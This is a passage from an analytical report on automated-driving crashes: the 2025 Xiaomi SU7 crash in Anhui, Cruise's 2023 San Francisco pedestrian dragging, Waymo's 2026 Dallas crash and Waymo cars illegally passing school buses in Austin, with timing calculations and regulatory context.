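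The time between warning and impact is less certain than the speeds. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts it at no more than three seconds, and other reports at about two. Xiaomi's timeline allows two to four seconds, or slightly more or less because it gives only whole seconds. *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that the warning came about 64 metres before the obstacle, a figure that is not in Xiaomi's timeline. A car at 116 km/h travels about that far in two seconds, so the distance may have been calculated rather than measured.

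### How far the car travelled

If the speed fell evenly from 116 to 97 km/h, the car averaged 29.6 metres per second and would have covered 59 metres in two seconds, 89 in three or 118 in four.

The stopping-distance formula gives 74 metres for a car braking fully from 116 km/h at 7 m/s² with no delay. A one-second delay raises this to 106 metres, and a delay of 2.3 seconds, a measured average for drivers, raises it to 148. The table gives the speed at which the car would have reached the barrier in each case, ignoring the slight slowing before the driver braked.

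| Warning to impact | Distance | Full braking at once | After 1 second | After 2.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 59 m | 52 km/h | 93 km/h | 116 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 89 m | Stops | 57 km/h | 104 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 118 m | Stops | Stops | 74 km/h |

The missing fractions of a second affect how much of the outcome can be attributed to the driver. Zhu Xichan, who studies car safety at Tongji University, told reporters that the driver had pressed the brake pedal only about 30 percent of the way, too little to slow the car enough. If she had four seconds, pressing it fully after one second would have stopped the car with about 12 metres to spare. If she had two, the same press would have reduced the impact speed only from 97 km/h to about 93. Zhu also thought that the warning came too late and that a panicking driver may not respond in the best way.

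When she took over, NOA also stopped slowing the car. From then on, only she or the separate emergency braking system could brake, and the emergency system did not activate.

### How long drivers take to take over

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines *takeover time* as the interval between a takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. It distinguishes this from the time budget, which is how long the driver has before the system disengages. The budget has to be at least as long as the takeover time, and longer if the driver also needs time to brake or steer safely.

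On that definition, the driver in Anhui took about one second, and certainly less than two. That is faster than the 2.3-second average TechNode cites from NHTSA for drivers responding to an imminent alert with no external threat in front of them. Slow reactions were not the problem, though the comparison doesn't prove that she had unusually good reflexes, because a visible barrier might well speed people up.

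For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at TU Delft tested drivers on a simulated two-lane motorway under nine conditions, combining three traffic densities with three distracting tasks. The tasks included versions of the n-back test, in which people judge whether an item matches one presented a fixed number of steps earlier. Between 30 and 60 seconds after automated driving began, the simulator sounded three beeps and displayed "Please Take Over!" on the windshield. Participants then had to drop the task at once and drive.

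The participants in the Delft experiment knew what the system could do and that a request to take over was coming, and the design left them enough time to stabilise the car. In Anhui the obstacle warning came 17 minutes after the driver switched NOA on, and more than seven minutes after the last prompt. The Delft system was also conditionally automated, which means the driver may do something else until the request arrives. People in such an experiment probably respond faster than they would late at night on a long drive, although a real barrier gives them a stronger reason to react than a beep does.

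*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier research that takeover time depends strongly on conditions and does not by itself show whether a takeover was safe, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation. It also notes that most research reports averages. An average is a poor basis for a warning, since one that gave drivers exactly 2.3 seconds would leave the slower ones no time even to touch the brake.

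Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 called for a far longer interval of at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control, according to TechNode. At 116 km/h, a car travels 322 metres in that time and needs another 74 metres to stop.

### Why the warning could not help

Suppose the specification is "when the software detects an obstacle in the lane, warn the driver and slow down". Xiaomi's timeline is consistent with a car that followed this rule, but the rule sets no minimum detection distance. A warning is useful to a driver who has not already noticed the danger only if it leaves enough distance to take over and stop before the obstacle. If the sensors cannot reliably recognise a barrier at that distance in the dark, the car can follow the rule every time and still warn too late. The first detection that Xiaomi reports came at the warning itself, whereas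 Uber's software in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg early but did not brake in time. Xiaomi's summary does not show whether its software had registered something earlier and discarded it.

The car was the standard SU7, which has no lidar. According to TechNode, lidar measures the shape of objects more precisely than cameras and radar in low light, and at longer range. Lidar might have detected the barrier sooner, but nobody seems to have published a test comparing SU7s with and without it at a similar closure. Having lidar did not prevent the fatal crash involving Uber's test car.

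Xiaomi said the SU7's emergency braking could respond to a stationary vehicle at night at up to 120 km/h, so a parked car in the same place would have been within its stated limits. But the system did not respond to traffic cones, barriers or guardrails, a restriction that TechNode links to the risk of false braking. Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025) adds water-filled barriers, stones and animals to the list. Roadworks consist largely of objects on that list. The omission was part of the design, as it was with Tesla's emergency braking and crossing lorries.

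As the driver of a Level 2 car, she had a legal duty to watch the road without waiting for a warning. Under Xiaomi's manual, drivers must stay in control at all times and are responsible for accidents. The car had also alerted her twice about her attention, and a defender of the system could add that a motorway closure ought to have signs well before it. But the warning before the crash came too late for an inattentive driver, the only kind who would need it. Zhu Xichan argued that the car should have stopped offering NOA to her after two ineffective reminders. The published timeline contains one distraction alert and one prompt to hold the wheel, more than eight minutes apart, so it is not clear that she ignored either.

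### Slowing down before the barrier is visible

A car that cannot recognise a barrier from far enough away to stop can drive more slowly. If the SU7 detected the obstacle 59 metres away, a driver with a takeover time of 2.3 seconds could have stopped in time only at speeds up to about 61 km/h. At 89 metres the maximum speed would have been 82 km/h, and at 118 metres about 100 km/h. The car's speed of 116 km/h was too fast for an average driver who relied on the warning, even on the reading most favourable to Xiaomi.

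Xiaomi later changed the software in this direction. Wu (2025) reported in *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* that China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 standard SU7s on 19 September 2025. The regulator was concerned about how the motorway assistance system performed in extreme situations. According to The Bamboo Works, the remedy was an over-the-air update that improved the car's speed control and added a "dynamic speed function", with no new hardware. Whether the update could have prevented the Anhui crash depends on how much the car now slows, and for what.

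A car doing 60 km/h on a clear motorway at night is a hazard to the traffic behind it, so a permanent limit that low is hardly practical. Map data would let the car slow only where there is a reason to. An alert one kilometre before a closure gives a driver 31 seconds' warning at 116 km/h. Lin Zhigui, an engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling, told China News Weekly (2025) that maps already marked roadworks and that carmakers' systems would receive this information in future. It is not public whether any map marked the closure near Tongling. Road crews can also set up or move a closure before a map shows it, so the car should never treat a road as clear just because the map shows no roadworks.

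The other possibility is to keep the function off. In the weeks after the crash, motorway signs in Anhui, Jiangsu and Zhejiang told drivers to switch off assisted driving at roadworks ahead, but signs only help drivers who are already paying attention. It would be safer for the car to switch NOA off itself, early and with a long handover, wherever map data or the first cones indicate that the lane may stop. Drivers would lose some convenience and face the closure without assistance, but they would know that they were driving.

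### What is still unknown

Tongling set up a team to investigate, but no official finding on the cause seems to be public. That would not be unusual, since accident reports and forensic findings in China are usually closed to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*. Xiaomi's timeline therefore remains the main evidence, and the company has an obvious interest in how people read it.

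The families asked why the car burned and whether the doors had locked. Xiaomi denied that the car had ignited spontaneously. It suspected that the impact had severely damaged the car, but said it had not been able to examine the wreck. Zhu Xichan thought any car with a current lithium battery might have burned after hitting a post at nearly 100 km/h, because a crushed cell can short-circuit and ignite immediately.

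Xiaomi said it could not tell whether the doors would have opened. Shen, reporting for the news site Jiemian, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that all four doors have mechanical releases beneath interior storage panels, which work without power. Sun and Zhang (2025) write in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧* that the electronic locks failed when the power did, but the same newspaper page carries Xiaomi's statement that nobody had established this. A second SU7 crash, in Chengdu that October, makes such a failure plausible. According to official findings reported by the magazine Caixin, the impact cut power to the door handles and trapped the driver in the fire. He was suspected of drunk driving and was travelling at 167 km/h. The Chengdu findings cannot establish what happened in Anhui, where it is not publicly known whether the students survived the impact.

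Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, apologised on 1 April and promised that the company would not evade anything and would keep cooperating with the police, but he did not accept liability. Lawyers and industry experts told Southern Metropolis Daily that the driver is responsible when using a Level 2 system, but that Chinese rules did not specify who is at fault when the system alerts the driver to take over and the driver responds too late.

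### China's rules on driver assistance

In April 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to test assisted driving rigorously and avoid exaggerated marketing, according to an AI-generated timeline in Caixin's *Xiaomi Recalls 117000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver Assistance Safety Risks* (2025). By August the ministry and the market regulator had also proposed closer supervision of recalls and stricter production checks. Such oversight matters for over-the-air updates because a carmaker can use them to change a car's braking overnight. Handling the SU7 update as a recall at least put the change on the public record.

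A binding technical standard took longer. A national committee published the first draft on 17 September 2025, two days before the SU7 recall, and invited comments until 15 November, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The draft for approval was ready on 15 April 2026. Gov.cn's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that the ministry announced the final standard, GB 47955-2026, on 2 July and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will cover a large market. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* puts the share of new passenger cars with combined driver assistance at 70 percent in 2026, and the share with functions like NOA at more than 30 percent.

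"Combined" means that the system controls steering and speed together. The standard distinguishes basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems and navigation-assisted ones such as NOA. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists rules on how the systems function and interact with drivers, on data recording, and on instructions and training for users. Better records could settle disputes like the one over the last seconds in Anhui, if someone outside the company can see them. The decisive rules for the crash itself would be those on how far ahead a system must recognise a blocked lane, and how fast it may drive when it cannot recognise one at that distance.

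China is also making emergency braking compulsory for light vehicles from 1 January 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*. The SU7 already had emergency braking, so such a rule would help at road closures only if it required the system to brake for barriers.

The quickest result of the crash was a new standard for door handles. Regulators began drafting requirements after the crash, as Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025) reported, and in January 2026 the ministry issued a standard that requires mechanical releases inside and outside the car from 2027. In August 2026, Tesla, Xiaomi and seven other carmakers recalled about 4.27 million electric cars in China over their door handles. SU7s made up 390,435 of these, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tesla, eight carmakers recall 4.27 million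 EVs in mainland China*.

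## Pedestrians thrown into a robotaxi's path: San Francisco 2023 and Dallas 2026

In Anhui, Xiaomi's software handed control back to the driver, but too late to help her. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has nobody on board to take over, so its software must also control what the car does after a crash.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her in front of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. A crash in Dallas on 7 August 2026 began in nearly the same way, when an SUV threw a man into an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. That robotaxi stopped and stayed where it was, but the man died.

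### San Francisco, second by second

Most of the public evidence about the San Francisco crash comes from a January 2024 report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and from the partly redacted technical analysis that accompanies it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light, so their admissions against Cruise are more convincing than their excuses.

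At 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi nearer the kerb. After the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking first, and later fled.

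| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her |
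| 0.23 | Braking | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Rising from 0 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops again, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The technical analysis identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman concludes that safety work has to cover functional insufficiencies as well as faults.

### The collision in the next lane

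The software had been tracking the woman for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. It had correctly predicted that she would be out of the robotaxi's lane before it arrived, so the robotaxi kept accelerating and more than doubled its speed while she was walking in front of it.

Koopman argues that this may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian. A breach is not certain, because the law doesn't always require slowing down. But a driver who speeds up towards a pedestrian has less time to react if that person turns back.

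At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were also consistent with a collision in the next lane. According to the technical analysis, the software did not account for that possibility. It apparently had no way to represent how a collision would affect either of them. Within a second after the Nissan hit her, the software could no longer track her steadily, and the robotaxi soon began to accelerate gently again.

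Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and used the term "insane hypothetical". It is very hard to calculate where a person will land, but a car can slow down without knowing that. The table below applies the formula used for the Tempe crash, a = v²/(2d), to the recorded speeds and assumes that the brakes act immediately.

| Braking begins | Seconds before impact | Distance left (m) | Deceleration needed (m/s²) |
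|---|---|---|---|
| When the Nissan hits the woman | 2.9 | 23 | 1.3 |
| When she enters the robotaxi's lane | 0.78 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| When the software commanded it | 0.25 | 2.1 | 17 |

If the robotaxi had started braking when the Nissan hit the woman, it could have stopped as gently as a car approaching a red light. Uber's worry about false alarms and rear-end collisions hardly applies here, because gentle braking would have been enough and drivers in the next lane rarely hit pedestrians.

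The robotaxi would have stopped before reaching the woman, even without reacting to the Nissan, if it had held a steady 13.5 mph after she left its lane. With everything else unchanged, it would have been about 6 metres further back when she was thrown into its path, leaving nearly 13 metres to stop. It would have needed only about 7 metres, even with the same half-second delay before braking, if it had slowed at the same average rate as it did after the actual impact.

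The technical analysis found that the car would have avoided the woman completely if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane, but a half-second reaction is quick by human standards. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman accepts that some delay may be necessary in practice, since a car that reacts faster may also brake unnecessarily more often. He gives the software credit for a rule that treated the occupied space as a possible pedestrian, so the car braked hard even though the software could no longer classify what was in front of it.

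Crashes that spill into a robotaxi's lane are also plausible. On 26 July 2026, less than two weeks before the Dallas crash, a car in Los Angeles hit and seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The car, rather than the pedestrian, reached the robotaxi, but a system that ignores collisions between other road users is unprepared for either.

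### Why the robotaxi drove on

The robotaxi had already come to a stop in its lane when its software started the pull-over. Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop. Moving the car took several mistakes in a row:

1. The software had lost track of the woman, and the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar. The collision detector relied on what the software had tracked just before the impact, so it wrongly registered a side impact instead of a person under the front of the car.
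2. After a side impact, Cruise's rule was to pull over. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.
3. The software asked remote staff for guidance but did not wait for an answer. It set off 0.05 seconds after the car stopped.

A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman thinks the software's training data probably included no examples of people trapped under a car.

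The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement, which made the left front wheel begin to spin. Two seconds later, the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a halt, without detecting the cause of the slip. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

In most side impacts, another vehicle has scraped the car and nobody is underneath. Pulling over is then sensible, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis getting in their way. Koopman suspects that this criticism led Cruise to make its cars clear the lane so quickly, though the only reason in the public parts of the outside report is to reach a minimal risk condition.

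The rule is safe only if there is nobody under the car or against it. It makes sense to move at once only when

p × D < W

where p is the probability that someone is there, D is the harm of driving over that person, and W is the harm of leaving the car where it is until somebody has checked. If D is 10,000 times W, moving at once is right only when p is below 1 in 10,000. A rule that works in 999 side impacts out of 1,000 would then still be a bad rule.

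W was small in this case. The car was empty, it was on a city street with a 25 mph limit, and remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact. W can be larger on a fast road at night, where a stopped car is a danger and may have passengers in it. But p was substantial here. The software had braked because the thing in front of the car might be a person, and two seconds later it moved the car as if that were no longer possible.

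The check on whether it was safe to move depended on the same tracking that had failed before the crash, so the software was most likely to misjudge an impact when it had lost track of someone. Engineers could have avoided this with a cruder rule that, after any impact that might involve a person, kept the car still until a human had looked.

Cruise's software in San Francisco waited only a twentieth of a second before moving the car, although the car was stationary and a longer wait would have had little downside. In Tempe, where every tenth of a second mattered, Uber's software waited a full second before braking.

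### The case against the Nissan's driver

Cruise's main defence was that a hit-and-run driver caused the crash. Quinn Emanuel's report argues that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian first. Cruise also pointed out that she had crossed against the signal, and it called the event extremely rare.

The argument about the Nissan is correct but incomplete, because the same test also identifies other causes. The robotaxi would not have dragged her if it had not pulled over, and Koopman notes that the Nissan's driver had no part in starting that manoeuvre. The robotaxi had already stopped, and it then pulled over because it was following a rule that Cruise's engineers had chosen.

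Cruise has a better case on the first contact between the robotaxi and the woman. Very few people could have braked within 0.78 seconds, and the Nissan's driver had created the emergency. Koopman objects that the technical analysis keeps changing its standard of comparison. It accepts the acceleration towards the woman because the software predicted with confidence that she would be gone, a justification nobody would accept from a human driver. But when the software reacts more slowly than it could have, the analysis compares it with a human.

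Compared with a human driver, the robotaxi did reasonably well in the last second before the impact but badly before and after it. The technical analysis acknowledges that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved, and that an attentive driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking. It is fair to blame the Nissan's driver for the collision, but that doesn't excuse the robotaxi for dragging the pedestrian.

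### Dallas

According to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, Dallas police said a man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into a Waymo travelling in the opposite direction. Officers reached the scene just after 11:30 p.m., and the man died in hospital. Both vehicles stopped, and the driver of the first one cooperated.

Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, adds details from security video and from Waymo. The man had just left a convenience store with another person. He stepped into the street, and an SUV doing about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit him from behind and threw him about 30 feet. Waymo's account of its own car is as follows:

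- The car was travelling at about 24 mph when it detected the man about 150 feet (46 metres) ahead, just after he had stepped into the road on the far side.
- The software anticipated that he might cross into its lane, so the car began to slow.
- The car was doing about 5 mph when he struck its left rear side.
- It stopped immediately.

The police confirm that the Waymo stopped. Waymo is the only source for the detection distance and the anticipatory slowing, and CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) also cites the company for the 5 mph speed and the contact at the left rear. To confirm or correct these details, someone outside Waymo would need to examine the car's records and publish the results.

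Dallas police said that nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez. Two months later, the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reported only that Waymo did not appear to be at fault. Officials do not seem to have published a fuller finding, including on which impact killed the man.

Waymo's figures are plausible. The SUV was coming towards the Waymo, so a throw of 30 feet leaves roughly 120 feet (37 metres) of road between the point where the car detected the man and the point where he hit it. Slowing evenly from 24 to 5 mph over that distance takes about 5.6 seconds at a deceleration of only 1.5 m/s². Similar early, gentle slowing would have prevented the robotaxi in San Francisco from hitting the woman.

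### What might explain the difference

| | San Francisco | Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the human-driven vehicle | 21.7 mph | About 35 mph |
| Pedestrian's position before that impact | Had just crossed the robotaxi's lane | Had not reached the robotaxi's lane |
| Robotaxi's response | Kept accelerating | Slowed, according to Waymo |
| Robotaxi's speed at contact | 18.6 mph | About 5 mph, according to Waymo |
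| Point of contact | Front bumper | Left rear, according to Waymo |
| After stopping | Pulled over | Stayed |

The most obvious explanation is anticipation. Waymo's car slowed because the man in Dallas might walk into its lane, and this also reduced the danger when another vehicle threw him across the road. Neither car needed to predict the throw to reduce that danger. But Waymo's software faced an easier decision, because the man was still approaching the car's lane, while the woman in San Francisco had already left the robotaxi's lane. A robotaxi that slowed for everybody who had finished crossing would make little progress.

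Slowing for pedestrians can lead to rear-end collisions. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian in Denver in late August 2026. The police cited the human driver for following too closely. Such a collision usually does much less harm than running someone over, so slowing seems worth the risk.

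A car at 18.6 mph has about 14 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 5 mph. At 5 mph, the car can also stop in well under a metre once the brakes take hold. If the man had landed in front of the Waymo, its low speed would have given it a good chance of stopping short of him or hitting him only lightly.

The woman in San Francisco hit the front bumper, went onto the bonnet and then fell under a wheel. If Waymo's account is right, the man in Dallas struck the side of its car near the back, after the front had already passed. The Dallas crash therefore did not test whether Waymo's software would recognise a person trapped underneath and keep the car still, which is the ability that most needed testing.

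The timing was also partly luck. If the Waymo had kept to 24 mph, it would have covered the 37 metres in about 3.4 seconds instead of 5.6, and might have passed the man before the SUV hit him. Slowing down made a high-speed collision much less likely, but did not guarantee that the car would avoid him.

Waymo's cars may move after a crash, even though the one in Dallas stopped immediately. Waymo told Denver7's *What to do if you're in a crash with a Waymo* that its cars can detect a collision and alert staff, but may keep moving until they reach a safe location. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo driverless vehicles continues following latest collision with student* reports that a Waymo that hit a young pedestrian in Santa Monica in January 2026 later moved to the side of the road. The child had reportedly stood up and walked to the pavement. The published accounts of the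 Dallas crash do not explain the most important detail, which is how Waymo's cars establish that nobody is underneath.

The outcomes for the two pedestrians also don't measure how well the robotaxis did. The San Francisco pedestrian survived despite being dragged by the robotaxi. In Dallas, the first impact alone may have killed the man, because the SUV was travelling at about 35 mph, compared with 21.7 mph for the Nissan in San Francisco. At equal weight, the SUV would have had about 2.6 times the Nissan's kinetic energy.

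The San Francisco crash supports firm conclusions about Cruise's software because investigators traced its mistakes step by step. One crash is enough to show that a flaw exists, but it is much harder to show that there is none. Suppose a robotaxi with Cruise's flaw would avoid dragging anyone in half of such crashes, because of where people land, and a robotaxi without the flaw would avoid it in all of them. A single good result like the one in Dallas would then be only twice as likely without the flaw as with it.

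Simulation would be a better test than waiting for a third crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Elaine Herzberg's movements, and Waymo could do the same for the San Francisco crash, varying the woman's speed and where she landed, including under the car. Koopman published his timeline in 2024, so Waymo has had ample time to learn from Cruise's mistakes. It may well have done so, but the public accounts of the Dallas crash contain no evidence either way.

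### What Cruise's remote staff knew

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona who answered queries from its cars but did not steer or continuously supervise them. They connected to the robotaxi's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. They said they saw the woman "flung onto hood of AV" (autonomous vehicle), heard the bumps, and saw that the car was already moving to the side.

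Koopman concludes that the remote staff seem to have known of the dragging almost at once. Their quoted remarks show they knew the car had hit the pedestrian and then moved, but don't quite establish that they realised she was underneath while it was moving. They still knew enough to call an ambulance, and there is no indication that anyone working for Cruise did. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. Eight minutes after the crash, emergency responders at the scene were asking the remote staff over the car's voice link to keep it still.

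Cruise's own employees were slower to grasp what had happened:

| Time after the crash | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Cruise rates the crash as minor, based on the remote staff's description |
| 45 minutes | Contractors at the scene notice that the car moved after the impact, and find blood and skin on the road |
| 2 hours | Cruise raises the rating to major, with injury |
| 2.5 hours | The chief executive joins the online crisis room |
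| 6.3 hours | A message in that room states plainly that the car moved with the woman underneath |

No one has explained why people who had watched the collision described it as minor. Quinn Emanuel found no "conclusive evidence" that Cruise employees knew of the dragging on the night of the crash, but that finding doesn't cover the remote staff, who were contractors. The firm also found no sign that Cruise spoke to the contractors who had dealt with the car until weeks after the crash. Cruise had a written plan for incidents, but its staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive" and concentrated on the media.

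Koopman concludes from that night that, after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff before moving. He also concludes that remote staff should call the emergency services whenever someone may be hurt, and that companies should rehearse passing information between teams. He thinks Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early.

The Tempe crash suggests that a safety driver might not have prevented the first contact, because Rafaela Vasquez was not watching the road. A safety driver would have been more likely to prevent the dragging. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after her car hit Herzberg, while Cruise's robotaxi did not begin to pull over until 1.83 seconds after its impact, so even a driver as inattentive as Vasquez would probably have been braking by then.

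### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise met with officials and reporters on 3 October, the day after the crash, but nobody from the company volunteered that the car had dragged the pedestrian. By then, more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew of the dragging, and staff regarded it as the company's "biggest issue".

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed | Discussion of the dragging |
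|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that stopped at the impact | None |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The full video, with connection problems; the DMV says Cruise did not disclose the dragging | None |
| NHTSA | Not the full video during the meeting, though Cruise reportedly sent it | None |
| San Francisco officials | The full video | Yes, after the officials noticed it |

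Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself". When state and federal regulators did not ask about the dragging, staff felt they had "dodged a bullet". The city officials who did notice the dragging had no power over robotaxis.

Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse than the meetings, because a bad connection could not have affected them. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars when the crashes cause or may cause injury, death or property damage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Cruise's reports due one day and ten days after the crash both omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel's report attributes the first omission to a paralegal working with "little oversight", but it also documents that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft that didn't mention the dragging.

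Meanwhile, Cruise kept its robotaxis on the road. Its chief executive justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare "edge case" and citing the company's overall safety record. A repeat within a few weeks was unlikely, but the rest of the fleet still had the same pull-over rule. Koopman argues that a pause would have let Cruise concentrate on finding the flaw.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, watched the full video at meetings that began on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. On 2 November, Cruise finally described the dragging in a report to NHTSA and recalled 950 cars. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, the chief executive resigned, and the company cut its workforce by 24 percent. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that Cruise settled with the injured woman for roughly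 $10 million and was fined by California regulators, who concluded that it had been less than truthful. GM closed Cruise in December 2024.

Koopman thinks that the failure to disclose the dragging hurt Cruise far more than the dragging itself, and that the DMV suspended the permits largely because it felt deceived. This is plausible, but the DMV might have suspended Cruise for the dragging even if Cruise had told it everything on the first day. The DMV had already restricted the number of Cruise's cars in August 2023, after one of them collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on.

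Waymo released its figures on the Dallas crash within days, and Alvarez describes the company as forthcoming. Those figures favoured Waymo, so releasing them carried little risk. Its conduct after the Santa Monica collision is better evidence of openness, because its own car had hit a child and there was no other vehicle to blame. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that it voluntarily contacted NHTSA the same day.

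## Waymo cars near schools: Austin and Santa Monica, 2025 to 2026

After the dragging in San Francisco, Philip Koopman concluded that a robotaxi should wait for remote staff before it moves again. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and waited for a remote agent's answer. The agent answered wrongly, so the car drove past the bus, but it hit nobody. On 23 January, another Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries.

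A good overall safety record can hide hazards like these. Waymo announced a recall over the school buses in December 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said at the time that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That figure doesn't include cars that pass a stopped bus without hitting anyone, even if this happens every week.

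### The violations in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its stop signals on, and stay stopped. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 buses to record drivers who don't, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* give the district's early counts of Waymo violations. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports the violation on 1 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, gives the dates of the fix.

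| Date | Event | Violations so far |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | The school year begins | 0 |
| October | The district notices the pattern | 12 |
| 5 November | Waymo starts to install a fix and tells the district that updates are in place | 14 |
| 14 November | End of the period covered by the district's videos | 19 |
| 17 November | The fix is on all 3,067 cars | 19 |
| 1 December | A Waymo passes another bus | 20 |
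| Mid-January 2026 | The district updates its count | 24 |

In one case, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Austin ISD's lawyers described it in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

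Such violations also occurred in Atlanta, where schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

### How an update sent cars past buses

Waymo traced part of the problem to a conflict between two sensible rules. Its software stops for school buses, but it is also designed to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses.

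On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could calculate that a Waymo waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

In STPA terms, the unsafe control action was a stop that ended too soon. The rule about priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. Testing either that rule or the new predictions alone might well have revealed nothing wrong.

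Wendy Ju, an expert in human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge (2026) that it is hard to design for events without some understanding of everything that might happen. A stopped school bus is easy to foresee, and Waymo had a rule for it, but its engineers seem to have missed how a change to one part of the software would affect that rule.

The first violation that Waymo attributes to the August release happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the fix began to reach cars on 5 November. In October, NHTSA estimated in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, Waymo's cars covered roughly 12 million miles between the first known violation and the start of the fix.

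### One error in every car

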